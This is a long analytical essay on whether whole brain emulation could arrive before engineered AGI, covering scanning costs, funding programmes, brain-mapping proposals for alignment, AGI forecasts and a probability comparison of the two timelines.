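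The comparison with the genome project is reasonable for scanning. In both cases researchers know what they have to read and can count how much is left, and the price of each unit falls as the machines improve. But the genome project started with a working method of sequencing DNA, while the cheapest way of scanning a human brain exists only as separate pieces. About 8% of the genome was also still unread in 2003 because it was too repetitive, and other researchers finished it only in 2022. Those gaps did little harm to genetics, but similar gaps in a brain scan might matter a great deal, depending on which connections were missing.

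Researchers also didn't have to make the genome work in order to sequence it. The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project are closer precedents for a functional model, and Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that sceptics often bring them up. Blue Brain began in Switzerland in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent brain. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The best-known result, published in 2015, was a simulation of a piece of rat cortex smaller than a cubic millimetre, with about 31,000 of the around 200 million neurons in a rat's brain.

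The European Union's Human Brain Project took over related goals in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. The project replaced its leadership and shifted towards research tools and shared computing services. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain.

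Both projects tried to build large models before anyone had the wiring data or recordings needed to constrain them, so Markram's team had to estimate most of the connections from statistics. Schons's plan is better because it collects the data first and starts with a brain small enough to check. The two earlier projects are still a reason to doubt fixed dates for the functional model. Sandberg similarly argued in 2014 that nobody can tell which past projects this one resembles until it is well under way, when the comparison is of little use for forecasting.

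The zebrafish project that recorded and then scanned a single larva began in 2019. Seven years later its connectome was still unfinished, and a fish emulation would need other datasets too. A production line should be much faster than a first attempt, but three years still looks too short for a well-tested emulation of a small brain, and eight years looks more believable.

### What money can and can't speed up

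More money helps most when a job divides into identical pieces. With more money, a project can buy more microscopes, grow more neurons and run more computers, but it still can't start a step before it has the results that step depends on.

| Step | What it has to wait for | What more money can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate a fish or insect | Nothing | Record and map many animals at once | Rounds of building and testing |
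| Measure how neurons change | Nothing, for a first batch | Run many cultures side by side | One to three months for each batch to mature |
| Map a mouse brain | A reliable way of scanning | Buy more microscopes | Weeks of chemistry |
| Emulate and test a mouse | The map and the rules | Test several versions at once | Watching it learn over weeks or months |
| Build microscopes for a human scan | A settled design | Open more factories | Getting parts from suppliers |
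| Scan a human brain | A successful mouse | Buy more microscopes | Weeks of chemistry |
| Fit and test the human model | The human scan | Run more copies | Watching it learn |

Some invented but fairly hopeful durations illustrate how this affects a budget. The fish emulation takes five years, while other teams map a mouse and measure the rules for neurons. Emulating and testing the mouse takes three more years, while factories build the microscopes for the human scan. After the scan, fitting and testing the human model takes two years. These sequential steps take ten years, plus the scan. With N microscopes of the fast type, the whole programme takes 10 + 16,000/N years.

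| Microscopes | Cost | Human scan | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $0.7–1.0 billion | 4 years | 14 years |
| 16,000 | $2.8–4.0 billion | 1 year | 11 years |
| 64,000 | $11.2–16.0 billion | 3 months | 10 years 3 months |

Going from 4,000 microscopes to 16,000 saves three years and costs $2 billion to $3 billion, which might be good value in a race against artificial general intelligence. Going from 16,000 to 64,000 saves nine months and costs another $8 billion to $12 billion. A programme that started in 2027 would finish between 2037 and 2041, and adding more microscopes could not make it finish before 2037.

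A single failure could delay the programme by more time than the extra microscopes save. If the mouse emulation behaved oddly after a month because nobody had labelled an important receptor, the team would have to prepare, scan and test another mouse. Schons thinks each further mouse map would cost tens of millions of dollars once the equipment exists, so a rich project could reduce this risk by scanning ten mice with ten different sets of labels for a few hundred million. This would help only if somebody had thought to include the missing receptor in one of the sets.

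The 2026 memo estimates how quickly the sequence could be completed if AGI already existed and did all the thinking. It allows three to twelve months to work out the rules for neurons, two to four months to test them in a mouse, and two to four months to scan a human. The total is 7 to 20 months, with around $10 billion of equipment to run the scan as fast as possible. Nearly all of that time would go on growing cells, treating tissue and observing animals. A more careful project might also emulate a monkey before scanning a person, which would add to the total.

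## Who funds this work now, and what more money could buy

Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites that count from Zanichelli and colleagues and gives a guess that the field spends in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The guess may be a little low, since 400 people at $100,000 each would cost $40 million before equipment.

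A crash programme to emulate a human brain, costing $20 billion over ten years, would need $2 billion a year, which is 50 to 100 times a present budget of $20 million to $40 million. The memo's rough estimate is that a one-year human scan would need 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak to build the microscopes and process the tissue. Most would be technicians and factory workers, who are easier to find than neuroscientists. But the scan would also need 16,000 microscopes, and companies make only a few hundred comparable ones a year.

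Emulation research also depends on the much larger field of brain mapping. Most of the money for wiring maps comes from funders who want to understand brains or treat disease, and emulation researchers can use the resulting methods without paying to develop them. BRAIN CONNECTS, the NIH programme to map mouse brains, averages $30 million a year, about as much as the whole emulation field receives.

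### American public money

BRAIN CONNECTS is part of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative. Congress votes the initiative a base amount each year, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a supplement that varied from year to year and ended with fiscal year 2026. The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 come from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

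| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027 | Undecided | None | Undecided |

If Congress leaves the BRAIN Initiative's base funding at $234 million, its 2027 budget will be 45% smaller than in 2026 and about a third of its 2023 peak. According to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, 150 organisations have asked for $468 million instead.

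As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled the NIH's budget for fiscal 2027. The House bill rejects the president's proposed cut of over 10% and would give the whole NIH $100 million more than in 2026 (COSSA, *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). The Senate proposes an extra $500 million (AIBS, *Latest Public Policy Report*, 2026). Temporary funding runs out on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*). Even if the BRAIN Initiative got the House's entire increase, that would replace only about half of the lost $195 million.

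NIH funding has also seen a good deal of disruption despite its steady total, according to experts cited in Kim's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). One reason for concern is the NIH's policy of paying for some multi-year grants up front, which leaves less for new ones. Still, on 31 August the BRAIN Initiative announced a new grant programme on brain circuits that offers teams of three to six investigators around $1 million a year. Applicants had 38 days to apply, a timetable that a former grant recipient called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

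A million dollars a year is useful for an experiment but far too little to build a scanning line. The large BRAIN CONNECTS awards come closer. One of the biggest provides $24 million over five years for a centre led by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. The Harvard-led centre received $3.3 million in 2024, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), for a pipeline that could in principle grow to cover a whole mouse brain. These five-year awards date from 2023, so a private donor may soon do more good by keeping an experienced mapping team together than by starting a new one.

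### Others who fund or build

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying $19 million over five years for an observatory that Davi Bock will lead, according to the University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology*. This may be the largest recent American grant for connectomics outside the NIH's programme. Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly connectome. The observatory will combine fast electron microscopes in Vermont with sample preparation and data processing in San Diego.

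The observatory will probably do little to bring a human scan closer. Bock wants to open the equipment to biologists who lack it, for questions such as how a shark's eye works or how a parasite gets into the brain. He chose this over another "Mount Everest" connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). More people will learn the methods, but they will use them on many small samples instead of one very large one.

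E11 Bio, which developed the barcoding method, has a narrower aim. It is a focused research organisation with a fixed lifespan and a full-time team of engineers and scientists. This structure is meant to solve a problem that Schons also describes: the work is scattered among academic laboratories but needs something more like an industrial production line. Eon Systems, the start-up behind the virtual fly, works on the models and is the most open about aiming to emulate a human. Britain's Wellcome Trust produced the cost study that most planners start from.

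Chinese institutes have concentrated on modelling and computing. The worm model BAAIWorm came from Beijing, and the two human-scale simulations ran in Shanghai and Shenzhen. These three projects show that China has the computers and engineers for the last stage of an emulation project, but none of them supplied new wiring data.

### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

A different project with a similar name, described in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), aims to build a predictive model of the human brain from scans of living volunteers. In the first of ten campaigns, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Researchers record their brain activity first with a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which locates it to about a millimetre, and then with wearable magnetic sensors, which time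 it to the millisecond. A neural network learns to predict the recordings and is tested on conditions left out of its training.

A cubic millimetre of human brain contains thousands of neurons and, on average, about 140 million synapses. The scans therefore don't show how the neurons are wired, and many different circuits could produce the same signals, as researchers at Fudan University found with simulated brains of very different sizes.

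Stanford's team hopes to recover some of the missing detail by training a model to match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour. They hypothesise that the model will predict brain activity at a finer scale than either instrument can measure, and may rival recordings from implanted electrodes. If this works, it will be valuable for medicine, one of the project's aims. But the result would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because the network's internal rules need not match the brain's. The work could still help a later emulation project by providing scans of a living person to compare with the emulation's large-scale activity.

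### Mapping brains to make AI safer

Marblestone and Payne wrote the proposal *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They give a reason to fund connectomics that does not involve emulation. They ask Congress to add $30 million a year to the NSF's budget for five years, $150 million in all, to map the complete brains of five small mammals. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and storage, and $100 million for running costs.

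Marblestone and Payne argue that AI systems learn from reward signals, and that rewarding good outward behaviour may leave a system's internal goals unchanged. Mammals also learn from rewards, but structures deep in the brain send out several, sometimes competing, signals that guide most animals towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has completely mapped this circuitry in any mammal. Marblestone and Payne think a map could give AI researchers a reference design for motivations that hold up under pressure.

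They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. The list has a male and a female mouse, the monogamous prairie vole, the territorial tree shrew and the naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. Circuits that all of them share would be better candidates for copying than circuits found only in mice.

The plan needs the maps to arrive while AI developers can still use them, but it does not require emulation to come before AGI, or to happen at all. The schedule has a 10-cubic-millimetre pilot in the first year, a whole male mouse by the end of the second and the three other species in the fourth. If the money arrived at the start of 2027, the mouse map would be ready at the end of 2028 and the comparison in 2030.

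That is very fast. Schons allows about five years for a first mouse brain, and the Harvard-led centre's NIH grant covers only a fiftieth of one. The budget also assumes that software and barcodes will take over nearly all the proofreading. At the rate Google's PATHFINDER has reached, proofreading two mouse brains at $10 an hour would cost $148 million, almost the entire budget. Marblestone and Payne also have an institutional interest in the proposal, since Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched E11 Bio, Payne runs E11, and the new body would be E11's "sibling".

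A bigger doubt is whether a wiring map would reveal how the rewards work, because bonding depends heavily on hormones and neuropeptides, which don't appear in the wiring. The team plans to label the main neurotransmitters and cell types, which would help, but AI researchers would still have to turn an anatomical map into a training method. For supporters of emulation, the attraction is that a government that cares only about AI alignment or mental illness might pay for the first mouse connectomes, which an emulation project needs anyway. The drawback is that the same maps are meant to improve AI systems.

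### Why a billion dollars would not buy decades of progress

The memo's author calculates that a billion dollars is 10 to 50 times what the emulation field spends in a year. With a present budget of $20 million to $40 million, the multiple is 25 to 50. A field this small can't absorb decades' worth of funding quickly, because new laboratories take years to build and staff. The author expects the money to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

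A serious programme to find the rules of plasticity would be the most valuable use of the money, but it is also among the least certain to succeed. Hardly anyone works on the problem now, and solving it may require AI tools so capable that AGI would already be close. Mapping a mouse connectome is a safer use of the money, though the map could still lack data on a molecule that the model needs.

The author then estimates how much sooner a human emulation would arrive if a donor spent $100 million before AGI. The calculation takes for granted that AGI comes first and does most of the remaining work, so the answer is the number of months saved after AGI. For each possible date of AGI, the author guesses how much the rest of the field will have spent by then and how many months all that work will save:

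| AGI arrives in | Other spending by then | Months saved by the whole field | Donor's share of spending | Months credited to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 | about 30% | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 | about 15% | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 | 3% | 0.1 |

If AGI is five years away, for example, the donor provides $100 million of the $350 million total, or 29%, and gets credit for 29% of one month. This credit stays near 0.3 months for AGI dates up to ten years away, because a longer wait gives the field more time to produce something useful but also reduces the donor's share of the funding.

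The results depend almost entirely on the column of months saved by the whole field, which is a guess. In that column, even 20 years of work and $3 billion save only three months of a job that the author expects to take 7 to 20 months after AGI. The author reasons that superhuman AI would redo most of the earlier research better, and that the slowest step, finding the rules by which neurons change, can't usefully start until that AI exists. On this view, mouse scans and microscope factories would not shorten the total, because they can go ahead while the AI works on the rules.

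Dividing the credit by share of spending is also crude, because it gives the average value of a dollar, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar adds. The author seems to allow for this when comparing different sums. Spending $10 million saves 0.15 months, about four times its proportional share, while spending $1 billion saves only 0.5 months.

Those few weeks matter only if something might go wrong during them. The author's example is a global pause on AI that could collapse before the emulations are ready. If the chance of collapse is h per month and the emulations take T months, arriving Δ months earlier rescues the plan with probability of about hΔe^(−hT). This probability is highest when h = 1/T, where it is 0.9% for a 12-month build and a gain of 0.3 months. The author lowers it to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, then allows a 1% chance that emulations are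 useful and the world agrees to a pause, and assumes that success would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million. The return per dollar is five times higher for $10 million and six times lower for $1 billion, so by this estimate small, early projects are a better use of money than a crash programme.

### If early data last, or AGI is late

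The memo's appendix casts doubt on the claim that nobody can usefully study the rules of plasticity before AGI. According to the appendix, $100 million would buy a million measurements of cultured neurons with roughly existing methods. A very capable AI would choose better experiments but still have to wait one to three months for each batch of cells to mature. If a stored set of measurements let it skip one batch, the donor would have saved one to three months, or 3 to 10 times the estimate.

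At best, earlier work could save much more time. If researchers had already found the rules and tested them in a mouse before AGI, only the human scan would remain, and emulation would follow AGI by 2 to 4 months instead of 7 to 20. Getting that far would probably take far more than $100 million. If a donor thought $100 million had a one-in-five chance of saving three months, the expected saving would be 0.6 months, which is twice the published figure but still less than three weeks.

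More money could make a bigger difference if AGI arrives late. The last row of the table shows the smallest benefit because the table stops at 20 years and assumes that AGI comes first in every row. But 20 years from 2026 is 2046, just before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. If AGI took until 2060 and emulation would otherwise arrive in 2062, a programme that gained three years would reverse the order. Much of the work has to happen in sequence, so starting five years sooner could bring the finish forward by nearly as much. According to the memo, spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, would also meaningfully change the dates, but it is unlikely that anyone will spend that much on emulation before AGI.

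## Why many strategists expect engineered AI to arrive first

Whether a well-funded programme could make emulation arrive first depends on when AGI would arrive, and most people who have compared the two technologies expect AGI to be well ahead. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers tend to think the first AGI won't be an emulation. Opinion used to vary more between groups. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from more than a decade ago, in which 46% of the people at an AGI conference picked emulation as a main route to human-level AI, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

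### Likely, possible or very unlikely

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, distinguishes whether emulation will come first from whether that would be good. He considers three answers to the first question: emulation first is likely by default, possible with advocacy and targeted funding, or very unlikely even with them. Byrnes favors the last, so he hasn't thought very hard about whether it would be good. He guesses that emulation is something like 100 years away, but he wouldn't rule out AGI built on the brain's algorithms in 20 or 30. He gives part of his reason in Byrnes (2023), *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He doubts anyone can copy a brain without first learning how it works, and that knowledge would help AI developers too.

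Byrnes has also written that people worried about AI traditionally considered it desirable but unrealistic for emulation to arrive first, and he cites the report of a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, quotes the workshop's somewhat different conclusion that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. The participants saw considerations on both sides, but decided against acceleration because they thought it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which they considered worse. They called this their current best guess and acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had polled themselves.

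The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if engineered AI came first. A reader asked whether the argument about timelines also meant that humanity should avoid accelerating engineered AI, and a representative of the Singularity Institute agreed that it did.

Strategists writing on the subject since 2023 mostly assume that emulation will need either AGI's help or a halt to AI development. Carl Shulman said in 2010 that it would probably be better to have emulations first, but he now sees them as something to attempt after AGI. His *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) argues that advanced AGI could develop emulation quickly, and calls emulation a relatively promising project for early AGI.

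Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said in a 2023 interview that a pause of a few years would not be enough to solve alignment, and that he hoped for some form of human intelligence enhancement. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said its leading hope was a worldwide halt to powerful AGI, long enough to develop "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway". Under that plan, emulation would not have to be developed faster than unrestricted AGI.

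Even David Dalrymple, whose 2023 plan aimed for uploads before 2040, moved on to other work. He wrote in the comments on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* that he did so partly because he doubted uploading would save the world, even if the uploads could learn.

### AI in late 2026

AI has advanced a great deal since those comments. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. An analysis posted in early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. Its author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, also wrote *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, according to a listing by the news aggregator PulseAugur.

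AI is also getting better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

AI is doing less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

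### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of AGI cover a wide range, partly because people mean different things by the term.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI laboratories | AGI | 2027–2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| djbinder | AGI | By 2046, and probably by 2031–2036 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing trends | AGI | 2030s |
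| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that beat people at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

In November 2026, the podcaster Patel began to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away, and AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Erdil, a researcher, debated the question on Patel's podcast later that month. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but his median estimate for full automation was still 14 years away.

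The forecasts from laboratory leaders, markets and the survey come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. They found that forecasts from every method have moved towards earlier dates. The survey's median date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But changing the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, and nobody can check the forecasters' record, because none of the dates forecast for AGI has arrived yet.

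djbinder's claim that these dates barely overlap with those for human emulation is true of most central estimates, but not of the full ranges. The survey's 2047 falls close to Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation. Full automation of labour in 2116 would come decades after the usual forecasts for emulation, which cluster around 2064 to 2073.

The 2116 date is little reassurance for someone who wants emulations to help make AGI safe, because emulations would have to arrive before AI becomes dangerous, which could happen long before the last job is automated. The 2047 date is more relevant, but the researchers gave it in 2023, before nearly all the results described above. Most forecasts that take those results into account are earlier, though Erdil, who is also well informed, expects a longer wait.

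### How to combine two forecasts

Comparing two central dates doesn't give the chance that emulation comes first. To find that chance, take each year in turn, multiply the chance that emulation arrives in that year by the chance that AGI has still not arrived, and add up the results:

P(emulation first) = Σ e(t) × (1 − A(t))

Here e(t) is the chance that emulation arrives in year t, and A(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of that year.

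For emulation, we can use the successful runs of Sandberg's 2014 model, spreading the chance for each period evenly over its years. For AGI, suppose two timelines that start at the end of 2026. In the short one, the chance that AGI is still absent halves every five years, so the median arrival date is 2031. In the long one, that chance halves every 20 years, so the median is 2046, close to the survey's date.

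| Period | Emulation arrives | AGI still absent, short | Product | AGI still absent, long | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 2.4% | 43% | 1.0% | 79% | 1.9% |
| 2040–2053 | 22.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 50% | 11.2% |
| 2054–2064 | 25% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 32% | 8.0% |
| 2065–2080 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 2081–2120 | 25% | about 0 | about 0 | 8% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | | about 3% | | about 28% |

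Emulation therefore has about a 3% chance of coming first on the short timeline and 28% on the long one. If the two timelines are equally likely, the overall chance is about 16%, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that AGI is late. This is a good reason to ask people for their whole range of dates as well as their best guess.

The calculation treats the two dates as independent, which probably overstates emulation's chances of arriving first. Good AI tools and cheap chips would speed up both technologies, so if emulation came early, AGI would tend to come early too. Counting the runs in which Sandberg's model never reached emulation would reduce the totals by a fifth. A pause on AI alone would increase them.

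Sandberg's dates are also for emulation without a crash programme. On the hopeful schedule, a crash programme that started in 2027 would finish between 2037 and 2041. If it were certain to finish at the end of 2039, it would have a 16% chance of beating AGI on the short timeline and a 64% chance on the long one. The emulations would then need time to do useful work, and if that took five years, the chances would fall to 8% and 54%.

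If such a programme had a one-in-five chance of keeping to the schedule, it would give emulation a useful lead in under 2% of cases on the short timeline and about 11% on the long one. Byrnes's "very unlikely even with targeted funding" fits the first figure, and "possible with targeted funding" fits the second. So people can agree completely about brain scanning and still disagree about the programme, because they expect AGI at different times.

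### The difference in money

AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while emulation receives perhaps $20 million to $40 million. Even at $200 billion, AI's funding would be at least 5,000 times as large. The gap was already large a few years ago. World Finance's *The race to build a mind* compares the €1 billion that the European Union planned to spend on the Human Brain Project over ten years with the $56 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2024 alone.

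The funding gap shows that AGI will come first only if money buys progress at a similar rate in both fields and the gap lasts. The first assumption is shaky. Much of the AI money pays for chips that serve customers, and emulation also benefits from brain-mapping research that others fund. Emulation may also need far less money in total. A participant in the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan put its cost at about $500 billion over 15 years, or about $33 billion a year, which the AI industry's backers could afford.

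Microscopes would account for about a quarter of the total cost. Dalrymple estimated that scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 600,000 of them, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. Sandberg replied that making so many would bring the price down. If the price fell by a fifth with each doubling of production, the last ones would cost about 1.4% as much as the first.

The better reply to the funding argument is that the gap reflects a choice, but djbinder seems right that nobody is likely to close it before AGI. Investors have little reason to pay for emulation on that scale, and a government worried enough about AI to spend $33 billion a year on brain scanning would probably consider restricting AI first, which would cost much less.

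### Hours for software, weeks for tissue

AI researchers can try an idea on a small model and see the result within hours, but emulation researchers have to wait for chemistry and living cells. djbinder allows two months for each round of building and testing on a mouse, or six rounds a year, and calls that optimistic.

AI research can move much faster than laboratory work on neurons. A single batch of cultured neurons takes one to three months to mature. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

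AI can also speed up its own development. It already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. It will also help with the software side of emulation, but Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

Laboratories can make up for some of this by working in parallel. A laboratory that can't shorten a two-month experiment can run a thousand of them at once, provided it knows in advance which ones to run. AI development also has slow steps, since the largest training runs take months and new data centres take longer. How long emulation takes depends mainly on how many rounds of experiments must be done one after another. Thirty two-month rounds would take five years, which would still leave time for emulation in the 2030s if the work were properly funded.

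But nobody knows whether thirty would be enough. Each time a model fails for an unforeseen reason, the team has to design a new experiment and wait again. A field with short tests can work through many more such failures in the same time.

### What a half-finished product is worth

AI companies earn money from systems that fall well short of AGI. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Each improvement brings in customers and helps attract the investment that pays for the next one. An emulation project would have little to sell before it had a working mind, and early emulations would probably be unable to learn.

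In 2023, it still seemed that an emulation of that kind might be useful. Readers of the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan discussed a hypothetical medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, who is uploaded just before the exam without the ability to form new memories. One reader suspected that the copy would do about as well as the living student. GPT-4 could not solve such problems at the time.

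Byrnes replied that much of the "figuring things out" had happened during the months of study beforehand. He argued that an upload of a great physicist that could not learn might know far more string theory than GPT-4 but wouldn't write groundbreaking papers.

AI has since overtaken the example. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and by late 2026 AI was helping to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. A fixed-synapse copy of a gifted student, at around $40,000 an hour, would have very few customers. Early emulations will have to compete with better AI the later they arrive.

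Partial results could still find buyers in medicine. A good model of one brain region might help to test drugs or plan surgery, and governments pay for brain maps without expecting a profit. The Human Genome Project kept its funding through the 13 years it took to finish. But public funding on that scale depends on a political decision and doesn't grow automatically as the technology improves, the way AI revenue has.

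AI revenue doesn't yet cover its costs, either. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. If investors pulled back for several years, AGI would probably come later. This is one of the more plausible ways the long timeline could happen, but the slump would have to be deep, because revenue on this scale would fund a lot of research even without new investment.

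### Matching a brain without copying it

An emulation has to reproduce one particular kind of system, while an AI developer can use any method that works. AISafety.info compares this to predicting in 1900 whether the first flying machine would flap its wings. Knowing how birds stay up might have helped an engineer design a fixed wing, which is much simpler to build than a mechanical bird.

The comparison assumes that general intelligence, like flight, doesn't depend on most biological details. Byrnes expects much of the brain's size and complexity to be unnecessary in an AGI's source code. djbinder adds that evolution was limited to what chemistry permits, and that a good deal of the brain's computation has nothing to do with abstract thought. An emulation has to include all of this because nobody yet knows which parts are safe to leave out.

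However, the brain is the only system known to have human-level general ability. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, one contributor explained that brain-inspired AI might come early because neurons are already optimised for making intelligence and transistors are not. The same point supports emulation. An AI developer might be missing an ingredient without knowing it, whereas a faithful enough copy of a brain would include that ingredient even if nobody had identified it.

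This reply was strong in 2008, because AI researchers had little evidence that their methods would ever generalise, but it is weaker now. AI has matched or beaten the best people at mathematics and much of programming without copying a brain, so those abilities at least don't depend on biological detail. The reply is still somewhat persuasive for long projects with no clear test of success, where AI does worse. But emulation might lose the race even to an AI that lacked some human abilities, if that AI could automate most AI research.

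### People who expect a slower AI

The economist Robin Hanson has long expected emulation to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI, and still did as of 2024, according to AISafety.info. He has guessed that emulation will be possible within a century. His view depends mainly on how long he expects AGI to take. He used to ask experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and they usually answered 5% to 10%. At a steady pace, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries.

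Hanson's conclusion follows if the timelines are that long. If the chance that AGI is still absent halved only every 100 years, the calculation above would give emulation about a 75% chance of coming first. But he collected those answers before most of the progress in deep learning, and AI has not advanced at a steady pace. A researcher who had reported 5% progress in 20 years would have had trouble predicting that a score on freelance work would rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Hanson's view is easier to defend because he specifies "cheap" AGI, which excludes an AGI that costs more than human workers. But at present, emulations look far more expensive than either AGI or human workers.

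Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation, has spent much of his career trying to make emulation happen, but he is not clearly a dissenter from the view that engineered AI will arrive first. In a 2021 post, Byrnes discussed Koene's views on understanding the brain before emulating it, and he cites that post in support of his own case that brain-like AGI would come first. Koene gives reasons to think that emulation is possible and worth pursuing, but someone could accept them and still expect it to come second.

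Other sceptics think today's methods will stall on open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on those without. They still expect AI capabilities in general to keep improving quickly, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects.

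A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues supports the idea of a gap. They gave agents two unpublished research questions, and the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Epoch's experiment also supports this idea. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof, while a research strategy is harder to check.

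A stall in deep learning would not be enough to put emulation first. Byrnes expects large language models to level off before they can radically transform the world, but he still thinks AGI will beat emulation because he expects somebody to find a better learning algorithm. The stall would have to affect every approach to AI and, on Schons's optimistic dates, last about 20 years.

If AI remained bad at open-ended research until the 2040s, emulation would also slow down. When a model of a brain behaves wrongly, emulation researchers have to work out what they failed to measure, which is much like the problems that AI currently handles badly. In the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan, Sandberg expected AI assistants to speed up the routine checks but not this diagnosis. Human scientists would have to do it themselves, and the field now has fewer than 500 of them.

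## Whether emulation research would produce brain-inspired AI first

A large programme could give emulation more scientists and money, but, as Salamon pointed out in 2011, progress in hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience also helps people build brain-like AI. Bostrom worried that a project might work out some of the brain's methods before it knew enough to copy a person. AI developers could then use those methods to build a brain-inspired AGI before anyone had completed an emulation.

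### What the routes to AGI share

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out which technologies each route depends on. This is a simplified version:

| Input | Engineered AGI | Brain-inspired AGI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Essential | Essential | Essential, and probably more of it |
| AI research | Essential | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
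| Neuroscience | Not needed | Essential, mainly general principles | Essential, mainly details |
| Nanoscale probes | Not needed | Helpful | Probably essential |

Brain-inspired AI and emulation need different kinds of neuroscience. Someone designing a brain-inspired AI needs to know roughly how the brain processes information, and can invent a substitute for any part that nobody understands. If an emulation team did the same, its copy would be less faithful.

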